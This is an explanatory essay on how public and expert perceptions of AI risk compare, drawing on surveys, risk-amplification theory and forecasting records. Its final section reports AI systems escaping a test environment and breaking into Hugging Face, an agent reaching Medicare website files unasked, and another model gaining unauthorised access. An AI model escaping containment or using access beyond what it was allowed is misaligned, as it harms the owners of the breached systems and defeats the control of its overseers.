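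Among respondents who had an opinion, the two groups also held similar views about training data. About half of each said companies should need explicit permission from creators before training models on their work. Among all respondents, the shares differed more, at 37 percent of the British public and 47 percent of university researchers, because 25 percent of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5 percent of researchers.

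The comparison is imperfect because the researchers came from 92 countries and the public from one, although O'Donovan and colleagues found no major differences when they looked at British researchers separately. The response rate was also low. The paper reports 7.6 percent, which appears to count all 7,595 people who started the survey out of 99,516 invited. Only 5,318 (5.3 percent) finished, and the analysis uses 4,260 replies (4.3 percent). O'Donovan and colleagues expect that people interested in such questions were more likely to reply.

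A larger share of scientists than of the public sees both sides of AI at once. Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025), in *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts*, surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and compared them with the public. They used a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers about risks and benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues report the shares:

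| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

If "sceptical" means seeing high risks and few benefits, as the label suggests, then about 50 percent of the scientists and 47 percent of the public belong to groups that see high risks. The shares who see high benefits differ much more, at roughly 62 percent and 26 percent. A single question about whether AI is good or bad would not measure these views separately, because an ambivalent scientist may answer "good" while being as worried as a sceptical member of the public who answers "bad".

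### How each group weighs risk against benefit

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public about what AI might do within ten years. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 short statements, such as "AI creates many jobs", for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

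| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

Brauner and colleagues then calculated how strongly each person's ratings of risk and benefit predicted the value they placed on AI. On the same scale, their results amount to two formulas:

*experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit*

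*public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit*

Experts weigh benefit about 3.2 times as heavily as risk, and the public weighs it about twice as heavily. A 10-point increase in perceived risk lowers the overall verdict by about 2 points among experts and by nearly 4 among the public.

The public gives risk more weight than experts do, but its more negative average verdict on AI comes from differences in how much risk and benefit the two groups see. Putting the public's average ratings of risk and benefit into the experts' formula gives an overall value of about −20, almost exactly the public's own verdict. Putting the experts' ratings into the public's formula gives roughly zero, slightly above the experts' own −4, so the public's greater sensitivity to risk would not keep it pessimistic if it came to see AI as the experts do.

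Answers on individual statements also suggest that the public distinguishes less between mild and extreme outcomes. Both groups thought it likely that AI would destroy many jobs, with the experts rating it slightly more likely (57, against 46 for the public). They gave almost the same rating to AI dividing society. But the experts' average likelihood ratings were much lower than the public's for "destroys humanity" (−76 against −20) and "can no longer be controlled by humans" (−24 against +18). Across all 71 statements, the public's likelihood ratings covered a narrower range than the experts'.

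Brauner and colleagues take the experts' wider range of ratings as a sign that experts make finer judgements. Careless answers could also have narrowed the public's range, since random ratings pull an average towards zero. The public's average rating for the benefit of AI destroying humanity was −29, on a scale where −100 means useless. That average is hard to explain unless many respondents clicked near the middle, even though the researchers had already removed 254 people for failing an attention check, rushing or not finishing.

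Each of the 119 experts rated 15 of the 71 statements, so only about 25 experts rated each statement. Fewer than half of the 119 described themselves as an expert or a recognised authority, and most of the rest called themselves well informed. Despite these limitations, the 56-point gap on human extinction is probably real, but the 11-point gap on jobs may not be.

### A chief worry is not a probability

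O'Donovan and colleagues also asked the researchers to write down their biggest worry about AI. Only 3 percent named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11 percent, followed by misuse at 10, misinformation at 9 and the effect on jobs at 7. O'Donovan and colleagues treat the result as a corrective to the attention existential risk gets in the media and policy.

This is compatible with the 5 percent median for existential catastrophe in the AI Impacts survey, because one figure is the share of people who name a risk as their chief worry and the other is the median probability that respondents assign to it. If all 100 researchers in a department put extinction at 5 percent but worried most about misinformation because they see it every day, none would name existential risk, yet the median probability would be 5 percent. If instead three were certain of extinction and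 97 thought it impossible, 3 percent would name it and the median probability would be zero.

The 3 percent also depends on how the answers were sorted. The roughly 50 categories separated existential risk from worries about aligning and controlling AI (4 percent), unspecified worries about safety (about 2 percent), advanced AI (2 percent) and human disempowerment (1 percent). Adding these to the 3 percent would give at most about 12 percent, since some answers fell into more than one category. That is still a small minority, so loss of control is not the first concern that comes to mind for most AI researchers who replied, but this does not show that they think it very unlikely.

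The 3 percent has no good public equivalent. Rethink Priorities, a research group, mentions surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory in which about 7 percent of Americans and 11 percent of Dutch respondents included AI when they could name risks in their own words. But those respondents could give several answers and had not been thinking about AI beforehand, while the researchers had to choose one worry about AI.

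### When voters rated AI's risks as more likely

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024), an earlier American study, asked AI experts and registered voters about the likelihood and impact of 18 risks, ranging from misinformation and bias to the collapse of civilisation. In contrast to Wave 9, the voters considered the risks both more likely and more serious than the experts did, and they wanted slower AI development. Both groups preferred international oversight to control by national governments or companies.

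Pew found the same pattern that year. Thirty-five percent of the public and 20 percent of experts thought AI was likely to cause "major harm to humans" within 20 years, while 18 percent of the public and 46 percent of experts thought it unlikely. In two studies from 2024, then, the public considered serious harm more likely than experts did, but in 2026 it considered such harm less likely than they did.

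Experts may have changed their minds in the intervening two years. LEAP's experts raised their expectations of AI faster than its public between 2025 and 2026, though the change was small, at 0.2 of a level on a ten-level scale. The public samples also differ. Registered voters and Pew's random sample are probably less comfortable with AI than LEAP's practised forecasters.

The definition of harm looks at least as important. Pew did not say what "major harm" meant, so a respondent who thinks AI will leave millions of people lonely or out of work could reasonably call it likely. The Wave 9 question excludes loneliness and requires a single event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. People asked about harm in general can answer from their overall feeling about AI, which is mostly negative among the public. When the question defines an event, they have to think about how it would happen,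 and an expert who knows how many hospitals and power companies are adopting AI can think of more ways. This would also explain why the German public gave such high ratings to AI destroying humanity, since that phrase encourages people to react more than to work out how likely it is.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask a random sample of the public and a group of experts both kinds of question in the same month. Wave 9 is good evidence that engaged members of the public expect fewer deadly AI incidents than experts do. It is weaker evidence about Americans in general, and it does not show that the public expects less harm of every kind.

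### The direction of the gap on each measure

Items in the table are worded so that a higher figure means more harm or more worry, so a positive gap indicates amplification. Gaps of five points or less count as aligned. The figures from Pew, O'Donovan and colleagues, and Wave 8 are shares of people, except for the forecast year in Wave 8. The Wave 9 figures are median probabilities.

| Measure | Public | Experts | Gap in points | Odds ratio | Direction |
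|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew, 2024) | 51% | 15% | +36 | 5.9 | Amplified |
| Highly concerned about job losses (Pew, 2024) | 56% | 25% | +31 | 3.8 | Amplified |
| Expect fewer jobs overall (Pew, 2024) | 64% | 39% | +25 | 2.8 | Amplified |
| Do not expect a positive effect on the country (Pew, 2024) | 83% | 44% | +39 | 6.2 | Amplified |
| Do not expect a positive effect on the country (LEAP Wave 8, 2026) | 58% | 42.5% | +15.5 | 1.9 | Amplified |
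| Think risks outweigh benefits (British public, 2023; O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024) | 28% | 9% | +19 | 3.9 | Amplified |
| Think "major harm to humans" likely (Pew, 2024) | 35% | 20% | +15 | 2.2 | Amplified |
| Likelihood and impact of 18 risks (Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024) | Higher | Lower | – | – | Amplified |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information (Pew, 2024) | 66% | 70% | −4 | 0.8 | Aligned |
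| Highly concerned about bias (Pew, 2024) | 55% | 55% | 0 | 1.0 | Aligned |
| More worried about too little regulation than too much (Pew, 2024) | About 60% | 56% | About +4 | About 1.2 | Aligned |
| Expect AI to make people worse at relationships (LEAP Wave 8, 2026) | 66.7% | 68.4% | −1.7 | 0.9 | Aligned |
| Expect AI to harm elections (Pew, 2024) | 50% | 61% | −11 | 0.6 | Attenuated |
| Expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (Pew, 2024) | 33% | 62% | −29 | 0.3 | Attenuated |
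| Chance of an AI event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050 (LEAP Wave 9, 2026) | 35% | 62% | −27 | 0.3 | Attenuated |
| Year when AI can do eight-hour software tasks (LEAP Wave 8, 2026) | 2037 | 2030 | – | – | Attenuated, if faster progress means more danger |

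## Whether expert assessments are a sound yardstick

Calling a public response "amplified" suggests that people are more afraid than they should be. That follows only if the experts are right, and in the BSE case official experts were wrong for seven years. AI experts have tended to underestimate what the technology would soon be able to do, and they have no track record of predicting the disasters people fear most. Surveys also ask them whether AI's benefits justify its risks, which technical knowledge alone cannot settle.

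### The dispute over a "true" risk

In 1988 Kasperson and colleagues wrote that there is no "true" risk for society to distort. They called the technical concept of risk "too narrow and ambiguous to serve as the crucial yardstick for policy making". They described amplification as partly a corrective, because it makes society take account of costs that engineers' calculations leave out. Yet they set out to explain why risks that technical experts consider minor can cause great public concern, a question that depends on the experts' assessments. Radon, one of their examples of attenuation, counts as one only because scientists have estimated how many people it kills.

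Two critics pointed out the difficulty the same year. Steve Rayner objected that the metaphor puts the risk signal outside society, as if it existed before anyone had decided what to measure. Arie Rip asked, in the title of his article, whether social amplification of risk should be counteracted. According to Busby and Onggo (2012), in *Managing the social amplification of risk*, Rip worried that risk managers would try to correct a mistake in the public's mind. Busby and Onggo add that the mistake may often be in the expert assessment.

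The James Hutton Institute's *It was like the Titanic*, a blog post by a risk researcher, discusses Rip's question of whether "amplified" describes a miscalculation or expresses a value judgement. Researchers can count how often people mention the Zika virus on Twitter, but they cannot tell how many mentions would be too many. The author's partner, a statistician, understands the odds of a plane crash better than the author does but is more nervous about flying, and it is hard to say which of them has the wrong amount of fear.

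Bearth and Siegrist (2022), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework: A Normative Perspective on Trust?*, identify two assumptions built into the framework: that somebody knows the right level of risk perception, and that the public should trust them. They discuss Germany's decision to speed up the closure of its nuclear plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident, which some commentators called irrational. Studies that Siegrist co-wrote found that falling support for nuclear power had more to do with a decline in its perceived benefits than with a rise in its perceived risk. German politicians had promised that clean, cheap alternatives were readily available. Anyone who measured only opposition to nuclear power would have recorded an amplified risk and missed the larger change in perceived benefits. Polls on whether AI is good or bad have the same weakness, since the public and AI researchers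 disagree more about benefits than about harms.

In their 2022 review, Kasperson and colleagues call the objection foundational but do not really rebut it. They credit Jerry Busby, Dominic Duckett and others with addressing it by studying how people come to hold contested views of a risk, instead of asking whose view is correct. They also criticise officials who think the solution is to teach the public to think like experts. But they still define amplification in terms of hazards that experts consider relatively low in risk. The framework's defenders have therefore conceded most of the point. The framework can describe a gap between the public and experts, but calling that gap an error requires separate evidence that the experts are right.

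### Amplification as an accusation

In *Social risk amplification as an attribution*, Busby and Duckett (2012) propose that amplification is something people attribute to one another. When two groups respond differently to a hazard, each explains the difference by saying that the other exaggerates the hazard or plays it down. People were using clichés such as "crying wolf" and "scare-mongering" to say this long before risk researchers developed a theory of amplification.

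Their evidence comes from focus groups and interviews about diseases that pass from animals to humans. The 73 participants included farmers, vets, mothers of young children, food safety officials, virologists and journalists. The researchers had expected lay people to use official statements to correct their first impressions, but found no sign of this. When bird flu broke out at Holton in England in 2007, officials said the risk was very small. One group thought the outbreak was serious and attributed the official advice to a conspiracy between industry and government. Some participants accused the media of sensationalising bird flu, while virologists thought the media underplayed it out of scientific ignorance.

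This way of reasoning can make people very hard to persuade. Suppose a woman rates a danger at 60 out of 100 and an official rates it at 20. If she treats his figure as information, she might lower her rating to 40. If she decides instead that officials understate every danger by 40 points, she adds 40 to his figure and stays at 60. If new evidence then leads him to raise his estimate to 30, she adds 40 again and gets 70.

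Busby and Onggo built this principle into a computer simulation in which a public and a risk manager interact repeatedly during an outbreak. Ordinary amplification was enough to polarise them, and suspicion of each other's bias made the polarisation considerably worse. In the more complex versions, anxiety stayed higher and economic activity lower indefinitely after the outbreak ended. The simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions, and the interviews behind it were too few to show how common such reasoning is.

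Arguments about AI often take this form. "Doomer" is a dismissive name for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe, and "hype" is the usual charge against those who say AI is, or soon will be, extremely powerful. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a conference in Berkeley where many people expected AI to match human intelligence soon. One speaker, Nate Soares, believes that superintelligent AI will kill everyone. Sceptics at the opposite extreme consider AI overhyped and practically useless.

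Experts who disagree about AI risk can dismiss each other's views without addressing the arguments. A sceptic may say that a safety researcher has read too much science fiction or needs alarming results to win grants. The safety researcher may reply that the sceptic hasn't tried the latest models or has staked a reputation on their failure. Such explanations are sometimes true, but anyone who accepts one has a reason to discount whatever the other side says next, including its evidence.

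The attribution argument goes too far if it implies that all these charges are equally valid. Tobacco companies accused their critics of exaggerating, the critics accused the companies of playing down the danger, and the critics were right. Evidence about cancer settled that argument, and evidence can settle parts of the argument about AI too. A researcher who warns that terrorists will soon use AI to design a virus can be accused of hype for saying that AI will be able to do it, and of doomerism for saying that the attack will happen. The claim about what AI will be able to do is much easier to check than the claim that an attack will happen.

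### Whether experts judge risk differently at all

*Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed the nine studies that had compared how experts and lay people judge risk. It found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public or more accurately. The Oregon studies of the 1970s and 1980s had helped make it conventional wisdom that the two groups see risk differently.

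Their main complaint was that the groups differed in too many other ways. *Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) gives an example from a later study of the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000. Of the computer experts, 93 percent were men and 88 percent were highly educated, compared with 63 and 41 percent of the lay people. The experts were also ten years younger on average. Sex, age and education all correlate with how risky people think things are, so a gap between these groups might have nothing to do with knowing about computers. But computer experts chosen to match the general population would be untypical of computer experts.

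Most of the nine studies did not check accuracy. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, knew of only one earlier study that had. In that study, 15 experts estimated annual deaths from various hazards more accurately than lay people did. Wright, Bolger and Rowe tested underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, and university students. Both groups ranked lethal events by likelihood quite well. The underwriters did better overall, but Thomson and colleagues describe the advantage as modest and note that both groups tended to overestimate the probabilities.

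Rowe and Wright's first conclusion does not apply to AI. Pew's experts were far more optimistic about AI than the public, and the larger share of men among them explains only a small part of the gap. It is harder to tell whether AI experts are more accurate than the public, and the answer probably depends on what they are judging.

Fergus Bolger and George Wright argued in 1994 that professionals judge well when two conditions hold: the task resembles their normal work, and they have good data and usable feedback on whether earlier judgements were right. Weather forecasters meet both, since they forecast rain every day and soon find out whether it fell. Where neither condition holds, there is no reason to expect a professional to do better than a novice.

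Thomson and colleagues tested people who came close to meeting both conditions. They compared 36 experienced Turkish army helicopter pilots, who averaged 2,412 flying hours, with 28 trainees, who averaged 55. All were men who had attended the same military academy, which removed most of the differences Rowe and Wright had criticized, though the trainees were about 11 years younger. Each man rated the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident from 0 to 100. The experienced pilots' ratings matched the actual frequencies more closely. They rated five incidents significantly lower than the trainees did, including lightning strikes (49 against 69) and electrical failures (30 against 50). Four of those five were among the rarest of the 13.

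But frequency is a questionable standard. The trainees rated a failed main rotor blade 77, while the pilots rated it 60. The trainees may have been thinking about the consequences of the failure rather than its frequency. Pilots with more flying hours were also more willing to choose the riskier option in hypothetical scenarios, which Thomson and colleagues suggest may be due to overconfidence. Experience can therefore improve people's estimates of risk while making them more willing to accept it.

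AI experts get frequent feedback about what new models can do, but almost none about catastrophes. The army's helicopter pilots, by contrast, learn even from rare accidents because a committee investigates each one and sends a report to every unit.

### The forecasting record

Experts' record of forecasting AI capabilities has not been impressive. Between June and October 2022, 169 people, some of them subject experts and others superforecasters, joined the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scores their forecasts on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Across all 38, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate.

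Both groups underestimated AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that language models went on to achieve on three standard tests:

| Test | Subject | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
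| QuALITY | Understanding long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |

On average, the experts gave the actual results a 30 percent chance and the superforecasters gave them 12 percent. Three tests are a small sample, and they are not independent, because general improvements in language models raised the scores on all of them.

A later set of forecasts gave a similar result. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders expected slightly too much. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most forecasters,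 so the conclusion favours him, but he also reports that he underestimated progress himself. He had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94 percent by September.

In 2025, members of the LEAP panel made forecasts about the same test, FrontierMath. Twenty-three percent of the experts and 6 percent of the public expected AI to have more or less mastered it by the end of 2030. The experts were more accurate, although most of them were also wrong.

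Experts can also disagree widely, which a single figure does not show. The median LEAP expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent or more, and another quarter at 30 percent or less. Mills reported that, a year after these forecasts, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems.

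### Why accuracy about capabilities does not settle accuracy about harm

A forecast of catastrophe combines a forecast of how capable AI will become with a judgement about what will happen if it does. With only two scenarios, the calculation is:

*chance of catastrophe = (chance of rapid progress × chance of catastrophe if progress is rapid) + (chance of slow progress × chance of catastrophe if progress is slow)*

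In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert gave a 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 if progress is rapid and 1 percent if it is slow. On those figures, a 25 percent chance of rapid progress implies a total risk of 2 percent, and a 75 percent chance implies 4 percent. The record of the past few years is a reason to move from 25 percent towards 75, but it doesn't help decide whether the 5 percent should be 0.5 or 50. The risk under rapid progress depends on whether developers can control their systems, what criminals and armies do with them, and how far AI also strengthens defences.

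The tournament results support this. In 2022 the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4 percent. The two groups scored almost equally on the 38 short-term questions, so we cannot use those scores to judge which estimate is closer to the truth. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no meaningful link between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. The experts' smaller errors on AI progress are some reason to give their view of AI more weight, but accurate forecasts of AI test scores don't guarantee accurate forecasts of extinction.

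Forecasts of harm are also hard to score because people act on them. Bearth and Siegrist point out that when health authorities contain an outbreak, people may wrongly conclude that the authorities overreacted. If a company withholds a dangerous model because of a warning, the harm will not happen and the warning may look alarmist. The BSE forecasts are hard to score for the same reason, since measures to keep infected tissue out of food presumably saved some of the people whom the more pessimistic scientists expected to die.

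### Interests and values

Experts on a technology often earn their living from it. *Intuitive toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) found that toxicologists in industry, universities and government differed in their judgements of chemical risks. Financial interest may explain some of the difference, but people also choose employers whose outlook they share. The toxicologists were also sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effect on human health, so some apparent disputes between experts and the public are partly disputes among experts.

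AI experts' employers seem to matter more for their trust in companies than for their forecasts. In Pew's survey, experts at universities were much more likely than those at companies to lack confidence in how companies develop AI. The LEAP panel's forecasts of AI progress hardly differed between computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from the AI industry. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of these groups, 32 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. This suggests that financial interest doesn't distort forecasts of progress much. But only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked for one of five leading AI companies, so people with a great deal to gain were a small part of the sample. The forecasts were also about progress, and industry experts may be more tempted to shade their answers about harm. Safety researchers have the opposite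 interest, because their funding depends on people taking the danger seriously.

Even accurate and disinterested experts could not say how much risk people ought to accept. After Fukushima, German chancellor Angela Merkel, who had strongly supported nuclear power, announced that she would no longer accept its residual risk, although it was small. An engineer could have confirmed that the risk was small, but that would not have given her a reason to accept it.

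People are entitled to care about who bears a risk and who chose it. An engineer with shares in an AI company and a call-centre worker might agree that AI has a 20 percent chance of eliminating her job within five years. She would lose her income if that happened, while he stands to gain, so she can be more worried than he is without either of them being mistaken. Pew's experts were in fact far more likely than the public to think that AI would benefit them personally. Many members of the public have also had little say in whether their employer, their bank or their child's school uses AI.

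Different values do not justify every disagreement, however. The call-centre worker's position is a good reason to worry more about a 20 percent chance, but not to estimate that chance at 60 percent. Different priorities also seem to explain little of the overall gap between the public and experts. In Brauner and colleagues' German survey, the gap came mostly from how much risk and benefit each group saw, and hardly at all from how each group weighed them. The survey did not measure whether people chose the risk, so it may understate the role of values.

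### Which comparisons survive

The objections are weakest for forecasts of defined, dated events. These forecasts can be checked against what happens, the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's values or interests, and experts have so far been more accurate than the public. The public respondents in LEAP expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks seven years later than the experts do, and they are probably wrong. Because experts have tended to underestimate AI progress, the public's error is probably more than seven years.

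The question about an AI incident that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050 also has a definite answer, but nobody yet has a track record on events of that kind. Experts have some relevant experience, because cyberattacks and failures of critical software already happen and engineers investigate them. Their 62 percent is therefore a reasonable but uncertain basis for judging the public's 35 percent too low.

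There is no such standard for human extinction. Superforecasters and AI experts in the same tournament gave estimates that differed by a factor of about eight, so a member of the public who says 1 percent is amplifying the risk compared with one group and attenuating it compared with the other. Comparing public estimates with either group's is still informative if we name the group, but it cannot show that the public is mistaken.

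Pew found that a far larger share of the public than of experts were more concerned than excited about AI. This is sound evidence that the two groups feel differently, but not that the public is too worried, because the groups expect different things from the technology and no particular amount of worry is correct for a given probability of harm.

The date of the expert assessment matters as much for AI as it did for BSE. When Pew asked about "major harm to humans" in 2024, a larger share of the public than of experts thought it likely. AI then advanced faster than most experts expected. If that has made them more pessimistic about harm, their current view may be close to the public's 2024 answer, which would then no longer count as amplification.

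## AI companies, scientists and AI incidents as sources of risk signals

Researchers measure public opinion against experts' estimates, but experts also supply many of the risk signals that the public reacts to. In the framework of Kasperson and colleagues, the sequence starts with an event such as a reactor accident, but the most feared dangers of AI entered public discussion as predictions. A physicist, an entrepreneur and a philosopher made the best-known early predictions, AI scientists later joined them, and by 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were also issuing warnings. That year, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) also caused incidents that officials and researchers treated as signal events. Even so, Americans answered a poll question about AI's harm almost the same way in September 2026 as they had in March.

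### The warnings of 2014

Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman, researchers in São Paulo, applied the framework to Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018. They wanted to know when significant numbers of users began to associate AI with risk, which risks those users had in mind and what had prompted them. They found that users associated AI mostly with existential risk, and that this association became popular from late 2014. Neri and Cozman attribute the change to public statements by experts, not to any disaster. Automated trading had contributed to the "flash crash" on American stock markets in May 2010, and a software fault had cost the trading firm Knight Capital about $440 million in August 2012, but neither event made the dangers of AI a popular subject.

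In the summer of 2014, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that far surpass human intelligence. In October Elon Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon, and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. That month the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) described the media as "buzzing" with the idea.

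Neri and Cozman base their causal claim mainly on timing and on what users wrote. They did not trace how the warnings spread between users, which they say would require a network analysis.

They also use the word "experts" loosely. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, followed the same debate in the press from 2014 to 2018 and found that the people issuing the warnings were eminent in other fields, while AI experts were largely absent. Manikonda and colleagues (2017), in *Tweeting AI*, studied ordinary Twitter users and found that posts about AI were more positive than the average post. AI experts wrote more negatively about the subject than other users did, but fewer people shared their posts. It seems that some specialists were uneasy all along, and that the unease spread widely only when famous people expressed it.

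Even then the concern did not spread far beyond Twitter. When YouGov asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, only 5 percent chose robots or AI in 2016, and 7 percent did in February 2022. Donors and officials responded sooner than the public. According to the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015), Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on existential risk. Galanos traced the warnings into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States.

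### Open letters from 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so the complaint that the people raising the alarm knew little about AI no longer applied.

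When YouGov repeated its British question after the May statement, 17 percent chose AI, up ten points in 15 months. AI was the only cause that more people chose than before. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two surveys, so some of the rise may be due to people trying the technology themselves.

American polls separate the two influences better. In April 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous, YouGov found that 46 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. In November, six months after the May statement, YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults the same question, and 43 percent were concerned. The April survey came only a few days after the March letter and may already reflect it, but the May statement did not produce a lasting increase in concern.

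A third appeal came in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Bannon's signature does not seem to have done much to persuade conservatives, who were no more concerned about extinction in September 2026 than in 2023, according to YouGov.

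Open letters tend to make experts look more alarmed and more united than they are. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent can sincerely sign one, but a reader who sees hundreds of names may assume that all the signatories think extinction is likely. Letters also leave out experts who disagree, such as the many in Field's survey who thought the risks were overstated.

### The incidents of 2026

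In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called it the first real-world loss of control over an AI system. The incident made it harder for sceptics to answer warnings about loss of control by pointing out that it had never happened, as they had been able to do for years.

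In September the Australian government revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a public statistics website for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, writes that the agent reached non-public as well as public files. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, writes that three other government systems may also have been affected.

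| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics website |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A serious breach with limited immediate consequences | No access to personal information; the files were "not particularly sensitive", according to the deputy prime minister |
| Delay | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July; OpenAI identified its own models as the cause on 21 July | OpenAI told the government on 10 September; the prime minister told the public on 24 September |
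| Reaction | Hugging Face went to the police; many observers called it a "warning shot" | The prime minister rebuked OpenAI and announced an inquiry, which will consider criminal charges |

Accounts conflict on the date of the Australian breach, and so on how long OpenAI took to tell the government. Coker places the breach in June, at least ten weeks before the notification. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), citing the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gives 18 July, which would make the delay nearly eight weeks. OpenAI sent the notification to a department's generic email address, and Albanese called the manner of notification unacceptable. The government then waited two weeks before telling the public. Its minister for government services said officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI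 briefed them on 22 September.

Both incidents closely fit the definition of a signal event, at least for the people who dealt with them. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, compared the data to something behind a fence that was not particularly high, but he was concerned that the agent had climbed it without anyone asking it to. The women who rated imaginary accidents for Slovic's group also worried more about what an accident revealed than about how many people it killed. After the Hugging Face breach, Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for deception, asked in Booth's article what to expect of much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one.

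The significance of the breach is less certain than these reactions suggest. Several experts told Booth that they could not judge its severity because OpenAI had not said how long the agents ran or what instructions they had. A breakout is less surprising if the agent was told to succeed at any cost than if it was explicitly told not to break out.

The breach may also have been less new than it appeared. An OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, said that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while", which would mean that insiders knew of several before the public heard of one. In April Anthropic had disclosed that its Mythos model gained unauthorised access during internal use. A researcher found out from an email the model sent while the researcher was having lunch in a park.

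### The call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, two days after OpenAI's email to Australia, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's warning that swarms of agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. This forecast is more specific than most warnings, and by mid-March 2027 people will be able to see whether the earliest date was right.

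The four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Their agreement followed the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who had issued a dire warning. Other parts of the industry soon objected (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026), and other forces were still pushing for faster development (Cheng, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, 2026).

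Amodei also proposed giving outside evaluators offices, access badges and laptops at the leading companies so that they could watch safety practices, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He wanted democratic governments to help the companies agree on common standards, and rival powers to agree on limits. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be the easiest limit to agree on, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves would be the hardest.

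### Whether warnings are a form of marketing

Some people see these warnings as advertising, because a company that says its product could threaten humanity is also saying that the product is powerful. If advertising were the only purpose, one would expect companies to emphasise dangers that make their models look impressive, keep quiet about failures that make the companies look careless, and give up nothing of value.

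Several facts are consistent with the view that AI companies' warnings also serve as publicity. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, in what could be record-breaking offerings, when their leaders warned about AI. Investors who hear that a model may soon be too capable to control also hear that it is very capable. A similar case on a smaller scale came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version because people might misuse it, a decision critics called a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse.

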